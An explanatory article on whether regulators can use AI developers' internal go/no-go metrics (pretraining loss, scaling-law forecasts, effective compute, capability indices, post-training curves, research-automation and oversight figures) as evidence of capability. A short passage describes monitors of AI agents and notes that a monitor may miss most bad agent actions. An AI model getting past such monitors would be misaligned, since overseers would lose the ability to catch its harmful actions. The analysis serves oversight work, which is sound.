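# Using AI developers' internal go and no-go metrics as evidence of capability for regulators

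## What internal go and no-go metrics are and why regulators might want them

An AI developer can afford to train only a fraction of the large models it can imagine, so it trains small versions, measures them, and uses the measurements to decide which large training run to start, continue, scale up or abandon. These choices are go or no-go decisions, and the measurements behind them are internal metrics, which the developer makes for its own use and normally keeps private. Outsiders who want to know how capable AI models are becoming have largely had to rely on the test scores that developers advertise and the amount of computation that went into a model. Some developers and researchers now propose using the private measurements as a capability signal, meaning evidence for outsiders of what a model can do.

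*MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on the reasoning model of the same name, describes one of these decisions in enough detail to follow. The model is a "mixture of experts", a network that contains many small sub-networks (the experts) and sends each piece of text through only a few of them. The team had to decide which layers should contain experts. Its existing design put them in every second layer. Two alternatives put them in every layer, and one of these also added a shared expert that handles every piece of text.

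The team did not need three giant models to find out. It tests such questions on a "scaling ladder", a family of models of the same shape and increasing size. The smallest uses 365 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) at a time, against about 35 billion in the finished model. For each model the team measures the error in predicting text that the model did not see in training, and it fits a curve to the errors of the existing design:

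L = A · C^(−α) + E

Here L is the error, C is the amount of training, measured in computation or time, E is the error that remains however long the model trains, and A and α come from the fit. The team uses this curve, known as a scaling law, to work out how much training the existing design would need to match a rival design's error. Microsoft AI divides that amount by the training the rival used and calls the result the efficiency gain, so a value above 1 means the rival is better. Measured in computation, the two rivals scored 0.94 and 1.03, which made them about as efficient as the existing design. Measured in training time, they scored 0.73 and 0.82, so the existing design could reach the same error in roughly three quarters or four fifths of the time. The team kept the existing design and committed about 8,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips to a main run on 30 trillion tokens of text (a token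 is a word or a fragment of one).

### Pretraining loss and perplexity

The error in that comparison is the error from pretraining, the first stage of training. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the procedure. The developer starts with a network that has random parameters and runs it on real text. At each point, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. A formula scores how well the network predicted the token that actually came next, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the real text more likely. This process repeats over a very large body of text.

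Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It includes reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, and training on worked examples. It turns a predictor of text into a system that answers questions, writes programs and declines some requests. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) makes the rough distinction that pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets it access that knowledge.

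Developers use held-out text, which they keep out of the training data, to measure the result of pretraining. A model may have memorised passages from its training data, so a good score on them would not show how well it performs on new text. Greene, for instance, tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models on news articles published a year after the models were released.

Pretraining loss is the average error on such text:

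L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(token | all the text before it)

N is the number of tokens, the sum runs over all of them, and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 1, and a large amount if that probability was close to 0, so a lower loss is better. Perplexity is exp(L), which gives the same information on another scale, so many writers call the loss "log-perplexity".

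Suppose the held-out text contains the sentence "The central bank raised interest rates", and the model has already processed the first two words. It gives "bank" a probability of 0.5, "raised" 0.1, "interest" 0.25 and "rates" 0.8. The negative logarithms are 0.693, 2.303, 1.386 and 0.223. Their sum is 4.605, so the loss is 4.605 / 4 = 1.151 and the perplexity is exp(1.151), or about 3.16. The model's average uncertainty was therefore equivalent to a choice among a little over three equally likely tokens. A second model that differs only in giving "raised" a probability of 0.2 has a loss of 0.978 and a perplexity of 2.66. Real measurements average over far more than four tokens, which is one reason developers take differences in the second or third decimal place seriously.

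Loss is also a measure of compression. With logarithms to base 2, the formula gives the number of bits per token that an ideal coding scheme needs when it uses the model's predictions. On the 2026 news articles, Greene found that the smallest Qwen3 model needed 0.80 bits per byte of text and a model over twenty times larger needed 0.60, while the compression program gzip needed 3.03. These figures leave out the size of the model itself, which is far larger than the articles. To predict the next word of a news story well, a model has to learn grammar, facts and something of how events tend to go. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, goes further in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, arguing that the intelligence of modern AI comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data, and that most other techniques harness what is already there.

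Loss does not measure ability directly. Raschka notes that it measures how well a model predicts tokens, not how well it performs tasks, and is struck by how closely the two still correlate.

### The argument from reliance

A public benchmark is a published test that measures success at tasks. Its questions or format are known, and developers advertise their scores. A typical example is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 2020. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 answered 43.9% of the questions correctly, GPT-4 reached 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. Developers have since stopped reporting the score, presumably because it had stopped improving. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%.

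Regulators might want developers' internal metrics as well as their published benchmark scores because developers have more reason to make the internal metrics accurate. A developer publishes benchmark scores to impress customers, investors and recruits, so it gains, at least for a while, from a score that flatters the model. It uses loss curves to decide how to allocate its chips, and if a loss figure makes a bad design look good, it may train that design at full scale and discover the mistake only after spending the money. It therefore has good reason to keep the held-out text out of the training data, repeat the measurement at several model sizes, and distrust results that look too good. A regulator that obtains the same figures benefits from that care. It also doesn't have to guess which of many tests matters, because the developer has already relied on these figures to commit its computing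 resources.

Developers do seem to rely on these numbers as the argument requires. Microsoft AI built its whole procedure for choosing designs around held-out loss. Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs, reports that the OpenAI team behind GPT-4.5 insisted on loss and perplexity as its core metrics, ahead of task benchmarks. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and a critic of some regulatory uses of loss, which makes the endorsement somewhat more credible.

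Regulators could also get loss figures early, because developers can measure loss before post-training begins and long before release. Loss doesn't have the kind of ceiling that models reached on MMLU within a few years. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete.

An internal metric such as loss may also be a better guide to capability than the measure legislators have chosen. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 operations of training computation to pick out the models that carry extra duties. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article on Anthropic's disclosures of December 2026, reports that Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, said most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less computation than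 that, including models that advanced the frontier. In the same article, Kaplan explains that better algorithms now drive most of the growth in capability, so total training computation reflects what a model can do much less well than loss does. A threshold that misses some of the strongest models gives regulators good reason to look for a replacement or a supplement.

Outsiders seldom see the numbers they most want. Anthropic gave the evaluation organisation METR deep access to examine how far AI was speeding up research at the company, but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers go faster. Disclosure has since improved somewhat, with OpenAI publishing its record of pretraining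 loss in November 2026 and Anthropic following in December.

Only some internal metrics are more credible because the developer relies on them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers measurements of how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. Anthropic presents them as a way to give the public and governments a better view of AI development. They may be accurate and useful, but a developer that misjudged one of them would not necessarily train the wrong model as a result, so it has less self-interested reason to get them right.

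The argument from self-interest is limited even for loss. Microsoft AI needed to know whether one layout beat another on its own choice of text and its own hardware. For that purpose, the loss figure didn't have to be comparable with Google's or show whether the finished model could break into a computer network. Self-interest gives a developer reason to compare two designs accurately, but it doesn't ensure that the resulting number measures what a regulator wants to know.

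### The doubt from Goodhart's law

A more basic worry is that regulatory use could make the metric less reliable. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to lose its value once people use it as a target or an instrument of control. The reliance argument applies to a number that nobody outside the company acts on. Once a reported loss can bring inspectors or stop a training run, the developer also has an interest in avoiding those outcomes, which may be stronger than its interest in an accurate number.

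Under a regulatory threshold, developers would want their models to look weak, though on public benchmarks they are usually suspected of making them look too strong. Weakness is easy to fake in a number that no customer sees. One of Kaplan's objections, as 机器之心 reports it, is that nobody buys a model for its pretraining loss, so a developer can let the loss look worse at almost no cost, whereas doing poorly on tests of the finished product would mean selling a worse product or lying about it.

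Commentators disagree about how serious this is. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) criticised OpenAI's ideas on the forum LessWrong on the day they appeared. The commenter Zach Stein-Perlman added that perplexity is "very Goodhartable", since a developer could surely raise it while barely harming the capabilities it cares about. Davidmanheim replied that pretraining perplexity is harder to distort than most plausible alternatives, but granted that a developer determined to spoil its score on a particular dataset could do so fairly trivially. Both accept that deliberate distortion is easy, so they disagree about how hard developers would try.

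A metric can stop being good evidence even if the developer reports it accurately. The developer could keep computing the old loss for the regulator, on the same text and by the same method, while its researchers based their real decisions on a newer measurement. The regulator would then have lost its reason to trust the old loss, because the developer would no longer use it to decide how to use its computing clusters.

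### Three uses of a reported number

A developer's incentive to manipulate a number depends on what the regulator uses it for. The regulator could use a reported loss to corroborate other evidence, to trigger a notification or an inspection, or to set a hard limit.

The mildest use is corroboration. The regulator reads the loss alongside test results, staff interviews and other evidence, and no consequence follows automatically. METR researchers Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) have already done something like this from outside in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They used OpenAI's published figures to calculate that loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years, then discussed how to interpret the change and what further data would help. A developer gains little by distorting a number used this way, and a false number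 has a fair chance of conflicting with the other evidence.

If the number is used as a trigger, a loss below a set value would automatically oblige the developer, but only to tell the regulator or let inspectors test the model. The 10^26 threshold for computation already works roughly like this, and Kaplan's proposal, according to 机器之心, keeps loss as an early warning beside several other measurements. The metric can be fairly crude, because it is only used to decide where to look, and the finding comes from the inspection. A false alarm wastes some staff time. A missed alarm is worse, because the model that most needed inspection doesn't get it, and a developer that wants to avoid inspection has a reason to cause one.

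A hard limit would require the most reliable metric. Developers would have to stop at a given loss until they had met some condition, such as having a better way of monitoring what their models do. Pachocki has proposed that developers commit to common limits of this kind, based on perplexity together with other measurements. The incentive to distort the figures is strongest under such a limit, because a developer that reports honestly may have to halt while a less scrupulous rival continues. Small errors also matter, since the figure has to mean the same thing at every company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, names two obvious problems with perplexity, that it leaves out everything post-training adds and that differences in data and method make scores hard to compare, but still judges it highly useful. These judgments are consistent, because both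 problems are tolerable when perplexity is used as corroborating evidence, even though they could make a hard limit unworkable.

These uses can affect each other, however. A developer that hands over its loss figures as background information today can foresee that a legislature might base a limit on the same figures next year, so it may begin to slightly distort them well before any limit exists.

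## Choosing which internal metrics to ask for

A reporting duty has to specify which metrics developers must report. "Pretraining loss" could mean the loss a developer forecasts before a run, the loss halfway through it, or the loss of the finished base model (the model before any post-training). Developers also track metrics other than loss. These metrics become available at different times and cover different parts of training, and a developer may base large spending decisions on one while hardly looking at another.

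### Forecasts from small training runs

The earliest number a regulator could ask for is a forecast. A ladder of small models, like the one Microsoft AI used to compare layouts, also lets a developer estimate the loss of a large model before training it. OpenAI described an early case in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* of 2023. It fitted this curve to the losses of small models:

L(C) = a · C^b + c

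This is Microsoft AI's scaling law written with different letters, where b is negative and c is the floor, or irreducible loss. The loss has a floor because text always contains some choices that nobody could predict, such as which of two equally sensible names a programmer gives a variable. OpenAI's small models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and OpenAI measured loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. It forecast GPT-4's final loss shortly after the main run began, without using any partial results, and the forecast was very close.

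A developer with such a forecast knows roughly what loss to expect for the money it spends. It can also notice a faulty run early, because the measured loss drifts away from the predicted curve. An outsider learns less from the forecast, because loss doesn't directly measure a model's skills.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tried to forecast test scores as well, in two steps. They began with a curve that treats model size and the amount of text separately:

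L(N, D) = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is again the floor. L is a "task loss", which measures how badly the model predicts the correct answer to a test question. One question describes a woman trying to bath a dog that keeps running away, and the task loss depends on how well the model predicts the right continuation. The second step uses an S-shaped curve to convert task loss into the percentage of questions the model answers correctly. A very weak model scores about as well as random guessing and a very strong one approaches 100%, so accuracy changes quickly only in between.

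The team trained 16 small "ladder" models to forecast the scores of two target models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The ladder models came in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and were trained on 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. Together they used less than 1% of the computation used for the target models. For MMLU, the forecasts were 48.4% and 51.3%, and the target models scored 49.0% and 51.6%. For ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the forecasts were 51.5% and 52.7%, but the target models scored 61.9% and 63.8%. The average error over all eight tests was about four percentage points.

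A forecast can be poor even when its curves fit the small models closely. The curves matched the ladder models' task losses to within about 1% on every test, but missed the larger models' task losses by 5% to 7% on average. The tests with large errors, including ARC-Challenge, tended to be those on which results varied more between neighbouring checkpoints (copies of a model saved at successive points in training), so a regulator could ask for that variation along with the forecast. On ARC-Challenge, the first step put the loss too high and the second put the accuracy too low for that loss, so the errors added up and the large models scored at least ten points higher than forecast. Such underestimates should worry a safety regulator most. Bhagia and colleagues also left out two tests on which the ladder models' scores did not rise steadily with scale. Scores for the abilities that most concern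 regulators, such as breaking into a computer network, may well not rise steadily either, because very small models can't do these things at all.

Developers were still fitting power laws with a floor in 2026, though Microsoft AI fitted them to training time as well as computation. But Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) argue mathematically in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that loss can be unsuitable for selecting models.

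A model with lower loss than another can also be less accurate. In an invented example, model A gives the correct next token a probability of 0.6 in eight cases out of ten and 0.01 in the other two. Model B gives it 0.6 in six cases and 0.4 in four, and in those four it gives a wrong token 0.5. A's top guess is right 80% of the time and B's only 60%. But A's loss is 1.33 and B's is 0.67, because A's two confident mistakes add so much to its loss. A developer that chose by loss alone would pick B, the less accurate model, though that could be the right choice where confident mistakes do harm.

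A regulator that asks for a forecast should also ask for the sizes and results of all the small models it was based on, since the sizes show how far the developer extrapolated. It should also ask for the developer's earlier forecasts and the losses that the finished models reached. A few years of these comparisons would show how much to trust the next forecast.

### Loss on private code

Once the main run starts, the developer can measure the large model's loss directly. In a recorded conversation in April 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and three members of the GPT-4.5 team discussed in detail how the company uses this number. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* collects notes and quotations from the recording. The team started work about a year before the run. It made trial runs to reduce the risk, introduced new features in a careful sequence, and checked that their benefits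 persisted at different scales. The team said that the results of such studies depend heavily on the choice of metric, and that the test text must not appear in the training data even "to the slightest degree".

Public tests could not meet that condition. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* explains that when a model is trained on much of the internet, its training data often includes the test questions or close variants of them. OpenAI instead used its "monorepo", the single large store of the company's own code. That code was never on the public web, so it was unlikely to be in the training data by accident. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes the team's name for the resulting metric, "monorepo loss".

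The team also used the number to manage the run. Engineers monitored it continuously for unexpected trends, and one compared interpreting the noisy signals to "reading tea leaves". They traced several seemingly unrelated faults to one rare error in a summation function of PyTorch, the open-source software they used for training. Some of the changes they made during the run helped more than they had expected. A regulator given a single value from the middle of such a run would not know whether it reflected the design or a bug that engineers would soon fix. The full loss curve, with a log of what the engineers changed and when, would be much easier to interpret.

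In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 base models, from GPT-3.5 onward, on one fixed set of text from the company's code. The sevenfold acceleration that Cotra and Denain calculated comes from two straight lines fitted to this series. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Because the test text stayed the same, a regulator could see such a change of pace in the numbers without knowing how the models were designed.

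The same series shows that the loss misses much of the progress in capability. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A regulator that followed only this loss would have missed most of that progress. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also had about the same loss, though OpenAI released them more than a year apart.

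There are also doubts about the measurement. OpenAI admits that the held-out text is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely. He also notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens partway through the series, which may affect the older values. The test text is code, which suits a company that wants models to write software, but a regulator worried about biological weapons would learn more if the developer also reported loss on scientific text. It is unclear whether a given loss implies a given ability, and the GPT-4.5 team found abilities in the finished model that nobody had forecast.

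### Efficiency gains as extra computation

Few people outside a laboratory have any feeling for what a drop of 0.04 in loss is worth. Developers often restate such a drop as extra computation, using the calculation behind Microsoft AI's efficiency gain. They solve the older method's scaling law, L = A · C^(−α) + E, for C:

C_eff = (A / (L − E))^(1/α)

C_eff is the new model's effective compute. Dividing it by the computation the model actually used gives the efficiency gain, also called the compute multiplier.

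Suppose the older method has a loss floor of 0.40 and a scaling exponent of 0.10, and a reference run using one unit of computation reached a loss of 0.70. The law is then L = 0.30 · C^(−0.10) + 0.40, where L is loss and C is computation. A new model uses two units and reaches 0.66. The older method would have needed (0.30 / 0.26)^10, or about 4.2 units, to reach that loss. The developer doubled its computation, and better techniques account for the remaining factor of about 2.1.

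Multipliers help a developer decide which techniques to adopt. Anthropic also used effective compute to decide when to test models for dangerous abilities. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023), which sets out the company's safety commitments as models grow more capable, required these tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and at least every three months. The October 2024 version kept the factor of four but applied it to performance in areas relevant to the risks. It also required tests once six months' worth of improvements in post-training and similar methods had accumulated. In February 2026 Anthropic moved to a policy centred on risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months.

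Effective compute would appeal to a regulator that now relies on a threshold for raw computation, because it counts better algorithms as well as more chips. Its weakness is the exponent 1/α, which magnifies small differences in loss. If the new model in the example had reached a loss of 0.665 instead of 0.66, its effective compute would have been about 3.5 units, below a fourfold trigger. With the loss still at 0.66, moving the floor to 0.35 and leaving the exponent and reference loss unchanged would also put it below the trigger, at about 3.4. Two honest engineers could disagree by that much about the fit, and the choice of fit would decide whether a safety test took place.

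The answer also depends on which older method serves as the reference, and a technique that doubles efficiency in small runs may do less in a large one. To do the conversion itself, a regulator would need the raw losses, the fitted parameters and the scale of the runs. Anthropic's move to regular reports avoids these problems, but when models improve quickly, a lot can change during a fixed interval of three to six months.

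### Capability indices

A capability index combines models' scores on many tests, so it can reflect the effects of post-training. The best-known public one is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. It addresses a limitation of individual tests that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*. Two models that both score 0% or both score 100% on a test may still differ greatly in capability, so each test separates models only for the short period when their scores fall between those extremes.

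Examiners face a similar difficulty when pupils sit papers of different difficulty, and they use a set of methods known as item response theory to compare them. Ho and colleagues apply the idea to AI. They give each model one number for capability, c, and each test a difficulty, d, and a slope, s, which describes how quickly scores climb as models improve. In its simplest form, the expected score is

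score = 1 / (1 + exp(−s · (c − d)))

A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the test scores 50%. The researchers then collect existing scores for about 200 models on about 40 tests. The resulting table has many gaps because few models have been run on every test. A computer searches for the values of c, d and s that bring the expected scores as close as possible to the real ones, for all models and tests at once.

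The joint fit allows comparisons between models that took different tests. Suppose the scores of models that took both of two tests give the easier test a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 2, and the harder one a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 1. Model P took only the easier test and scored 88%. The formula then gives it a capability of about 2, which implies that it would score about 27% on the harder test. Model Q took only the harder test and scored 50%, so its capability is 3, which makes it the stronger model even though P has the higher score.

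The formula uses only the differences between capability and difficulty, so adding the same amount to every value does not change the result, and Epoch AI has to fix the scale by convention. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a score of about 154 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. An interval that wide makes small leads uninformative. New scores can also shift the estimates for older models, so a regulator would have to record which version of the fit produced a reported value.

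An index is better for tracking the pace of progress. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and that the growth sped up in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models began to appear. OpenAI's pretraining loss changed very little over the same period, and its improvement sped up only in 2026. A regulator that followed both series would have noticed each acceleration and could have guessed which part of training caused it. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months. They also used capability scores and data on training computation to estimate that developers need about six times less computation each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations to reach in one year would take fewer than 3 × 10^24 two years later, which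 is a serious problem for a fixed legal threshold.

Ho and colleagues accept that a single number oversimplifies. A model could be mediocre at most tests and excellent at virology, and its index would not show this. Developers can also train models to do well on particular tests without improving them more widely, which distorts any index built from those tests. The argument that developers rely on the metric is weak here too, because Epoch AI builds the ECI from public scores and no developer has to base decisions about a training run on it.

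Anthropic's internal version, AECI, uses the same approach but adds tests that the company keeps private. The private questions are less likely to leak into training data, and Anthropic can compute the index for models it has not released. But outsiders can't recompute it from public scores. Anthropic may also have tuned its models more closely to its own tests than to other people's, which would raise their scores on its index relative to an independent one. A regulator that wanted AECI could ask for two fits, one with the private tests and one without, and look into any model whose position changed a lot between them.

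### Post-training curves

Between the loss of the base model and the index of the finished one comes post-training, and developers measure that as it happens. During reinforcement learning, they set the model problems that they have kept out of training, and plot its success rate against the computation they have spent. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues described such curves in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) with this formula:

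R(C) = R0 + (M − R0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R0 is the success rate at the start, M is its ceiling, C_mid is the amount of computation needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the rate climbs. The researchers spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) comparing training recipes. Some recipe choices changed the ceiling, while others mostly changed how quickly a model approached it. The researchers also used the curves to forecast the results of a single 100,000 GPU-hour run.

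Developers use these post-training curves to decide whether to run more reinforcement learning or stop. A developer that misjudged the ceiling would waste computation, so it has the same reason to be accurate as it does with pretraining loss. The curves also cover progress that pretraining loss misses. A regulator that had only OpenAI's pretraining loss over time would have had little warning of the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025, and post-training curves might have provided that warning.

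The main limit of these curves is that each covers only one collection of problems. Weights & Biases reports that when the GPT-4.5 team taught the model to reason better in one area, the gains did not transfer reliably to others, whereas improvements in pretraining helped broadly. A curve for mathematics may therefore be weak evidence of hacking ability. The regulator would have to ask for a curve in each area that worries it, and some developers may not train on those problems at all. Post-training also has no natural end. A developer can report a curve, release the model, and then resume training from the same point, so developers would have to report again after any substantial further training.

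### Measurements of the developer's own research

Some internal metrics describe how the company works, and the simplest is how much its staff use its own models. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its production codebase as of May 2026, up from a few percent in February 2025, and that engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. Heavy internal use is decent evidence that a model is useful, since engineers have little reason to keep using a tool that slows them down. The amount of code is weaker evidence of capability, because it counts routine lines the same as difficult ones, which can matter far more.

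Anthropic measured AI-led research, oversight and computing power more carefully. It published the measurements on 17 September 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to coordinate a slowdown. The Chinese technology news article *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) gives the values and methods.

To measure AI's share of research, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the result on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). By August 2026, Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level of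 collaboration or above, and none was fully autonomous.

Those figures seem to conflict with 80% of the code because the definitions differ. If Claude writes nearly all the code for a project but a person decides what to build, the stricter measure counts the work as collaboration. A regulator would need to specify the definition in detail, or developers could choose whichever one made them look more cautious or more advanced. The regulator should also ask people to grade a sample of the same tasks, because a Claude model judged how much Claude had done.

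Even a well-measured share of research does not translate directly into faster progress. When METR examined the acceleration at Anthropic, much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained quite uncertain about it.

The figures on oversight come from two kinds of monitor. One checks an agent's actions before they take effect, and in August 2026 it blocked roughly one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions. The other reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, about 50 of which go to human reviewers. These numbers help developers make decisions about security and staffing, but they are very weak evidence of capability. They are ambiguous even about safety, since a low blocking rate could mean that agents behave well or that the monitor misses most of their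 bad actions. A regulator could resolve some of this ambiguity by asking how often the monitors catch bad actions that testers plant.

Compute allocation is the measurement closest to a go or no-go decision, because a developer makes that decision when it divides its chips among projects. In the week from 13 to 20 July 2026, Anthropic devoted about 6% of its research and development computation to safety research. The share was about 12% for AI research carried out by AI. Anthropic calls the figures conservative because they exclude work that improves both safety and capability, and the computation that runs its safety filters. It adds that safety research often needs less computation than training a large model, so the share does not measure total effort.

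*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's view that computation is among the most verifiable inputs to AI research. That is true of total computation, which can be checked against chip purchases and electricity bills, but the split between safety and other research depends on how the developer labels its projects. One week is also a short sample, and a developer that knew the dates in advance could rearrange its work around them. A regulator interested in capability would learn more from how much computation goes to pretraining, post-training and small experiments. A sudden move of chips from experiments to one large run would suggest that the developer had decided to go ahead.

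### Matching the request to the decision

No single metric covers both the start of a training run and the abilities of the finished model, so a sensible request would follow the order of the developer's decisions. The ladder forecast gives the earliest notice, and the final pretraining loss on the same text shows how accurate the forecast was. Post-training curves and a capability index cover changes after pretraining. Measurements of research automation and oversight are useful for other reasons, but a regulator that wants evidence about one model should give them lower priority. The regulator can calculate effective compute itself if it has the losses and the fits.

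| Metric | Decision it serves | Stage of training covered | Earliest date at which it is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder forecast | Which design to train at full scale | Pretraining | Before the main run, once the small runs finish |
| Loss on private held-out text | Whether to continue, repair or stop a run | Pretraining | During the run; final value when pretraining ends |
| Effective compute and compute multipliers | Which techniques to adopt; formerly, when Anthropic tested for danger | Mainly pretraining | As an estimate before the main run; as a measurement during it |
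| Post-training curve | Whether to spend more on reinforcement learning | Post-training | Early in reinforcement learning |
| Capability index with private tests (AECI) | Judging the pace of the developer's own progress | Pretraining and post-training together | Before release, once the model has taken enough tests |
| Public capability index (ECI) | None inside the developer; outsiders use it to compare models | Pretraining and post-training together | Usually after release |
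| Internal usage and share of research done by AI | How to divide work between staff and AI | None directly; describes the company's research | After staff have used a model for some weeks or months |
| Oversight of agents | Where to add monitoring and human review | None directly; describes models in internal use | Soon after agents start work |
| Compute allocation | Which projects receive chips | All stages, if the developer breaks it down by stage | When the developer plans the allocation |

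## Testing whether an internal metric tracks capability

A developer could report every metric in that table accurately and still leave a regulator with little idea of what its models can do. Testing a metric means comparing it with a separate measure of ability across many models, preferably models that differ in only one respect. Researchers have done this mostly for pretraining loss. They found fairly good support for using loss to measure the base model's ability, but much weaker support for using it to measure the finished system's.

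### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the cleaner experiments. Large models usually reach a lower loss than smaller ones, so either size or loss might explain why large models could solve school mathematics problems on which smaller ones failed completely. Many researchers had attributed the difference to size, concluding that some abilities "emerge" once a model has enough parameters.

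To separate the two, the team trained models of 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). It saved checkpoints throughout training and tested them on twelve sets of questions. It could then compare a small model late in training with a large model early in training that had the same loss.

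At equal loss, the models scored about equally, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and school mathematics in English and Chinese), the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores climbed. On the multiple-choice tests, this threshold remained when the team gave partial credit for the probability a model put on the right answer, so right-or-wrong marking had not caused it.

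This is a good reason for a regulator to watch loss while a test of some dangerous ability still returns a score of zero, because the loss can show that a model is getting close when the test can't. But nobody could have worked out the threshold from the loss curve beforehand. The team found the threshold of 2.2 by looking at where the scores began to rise sharply, and that value applies only to the text and tokenizer the team used. The team also didn't train its models with reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily on their strongest models.

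OpenAI's staff formed a similar impression from experience. Weights & Biases describes the GPT-4.5 team's view that pretraining is compression, and gives this as the reason small improvements in loss can bring disproportionately large changes in behaviour. Lockwood quotes a participant in the GPT-4.5 conversation who said that lower loss means greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". That may well be true, but outsiders can't easily check for improvements that are intangible.

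### OpenAI's thirteen base models

The series that OpenAI published in November 2026 covers much stronger models than Du and colleagues could train. Pachocki released it to support using perplexity as a metric shared between developers, and accepted that it would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. A short summary of the article, overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Recent models have gone below 0.8, and OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. 机器之心 gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released by November. Perplexity on OpenAI's code fell from 2.7 to 2.1, which means the models' average uncertainty about the next token fell from that of a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens to one among 2.1.

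Astra's mathematical results showed a real change in ability. OpenAI states that an internal version of Astra produced them, and that the tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at the prices it charged for its Sol model (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). Earlier models with higher losses had done nothing comparable. This looks like the pattern Du and colleagues found, in which an ability is absent at one loss and present at a somewhat lower one.

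It is weaker evidence than their experiment, though, because OpenAI changed many things at once. The models near 0.76 also had the company's newest post-training, and nobody has published a comparison that applies the same post-training to a base model at 0.90. Mowshowitz also quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

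Pachocki has now made such a prediction. According to overfeed.news, he expects further transformative capabilities at a loss between about 0.70 and 0.68. He gives a precise range but describes the capabilities only vaguely, so almost any impressive result would seem to confirm the prediction. A regulator could make it testable by asking OpenAI to write down, before a base model reaches 0.70, which tasks it expects the finished model to do that current models can't. Repeating this for a few models would show how much the company can infer about capability from loss.

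### The change of pace in 2026

The two straight lines that Cotra and Denain fitted to this series meet at a breakpoint:

L(t) = a − b₁ · t, before the date t₀

L(t) = a − b₁ · t₀ − b₂ · (t − t₀), after it

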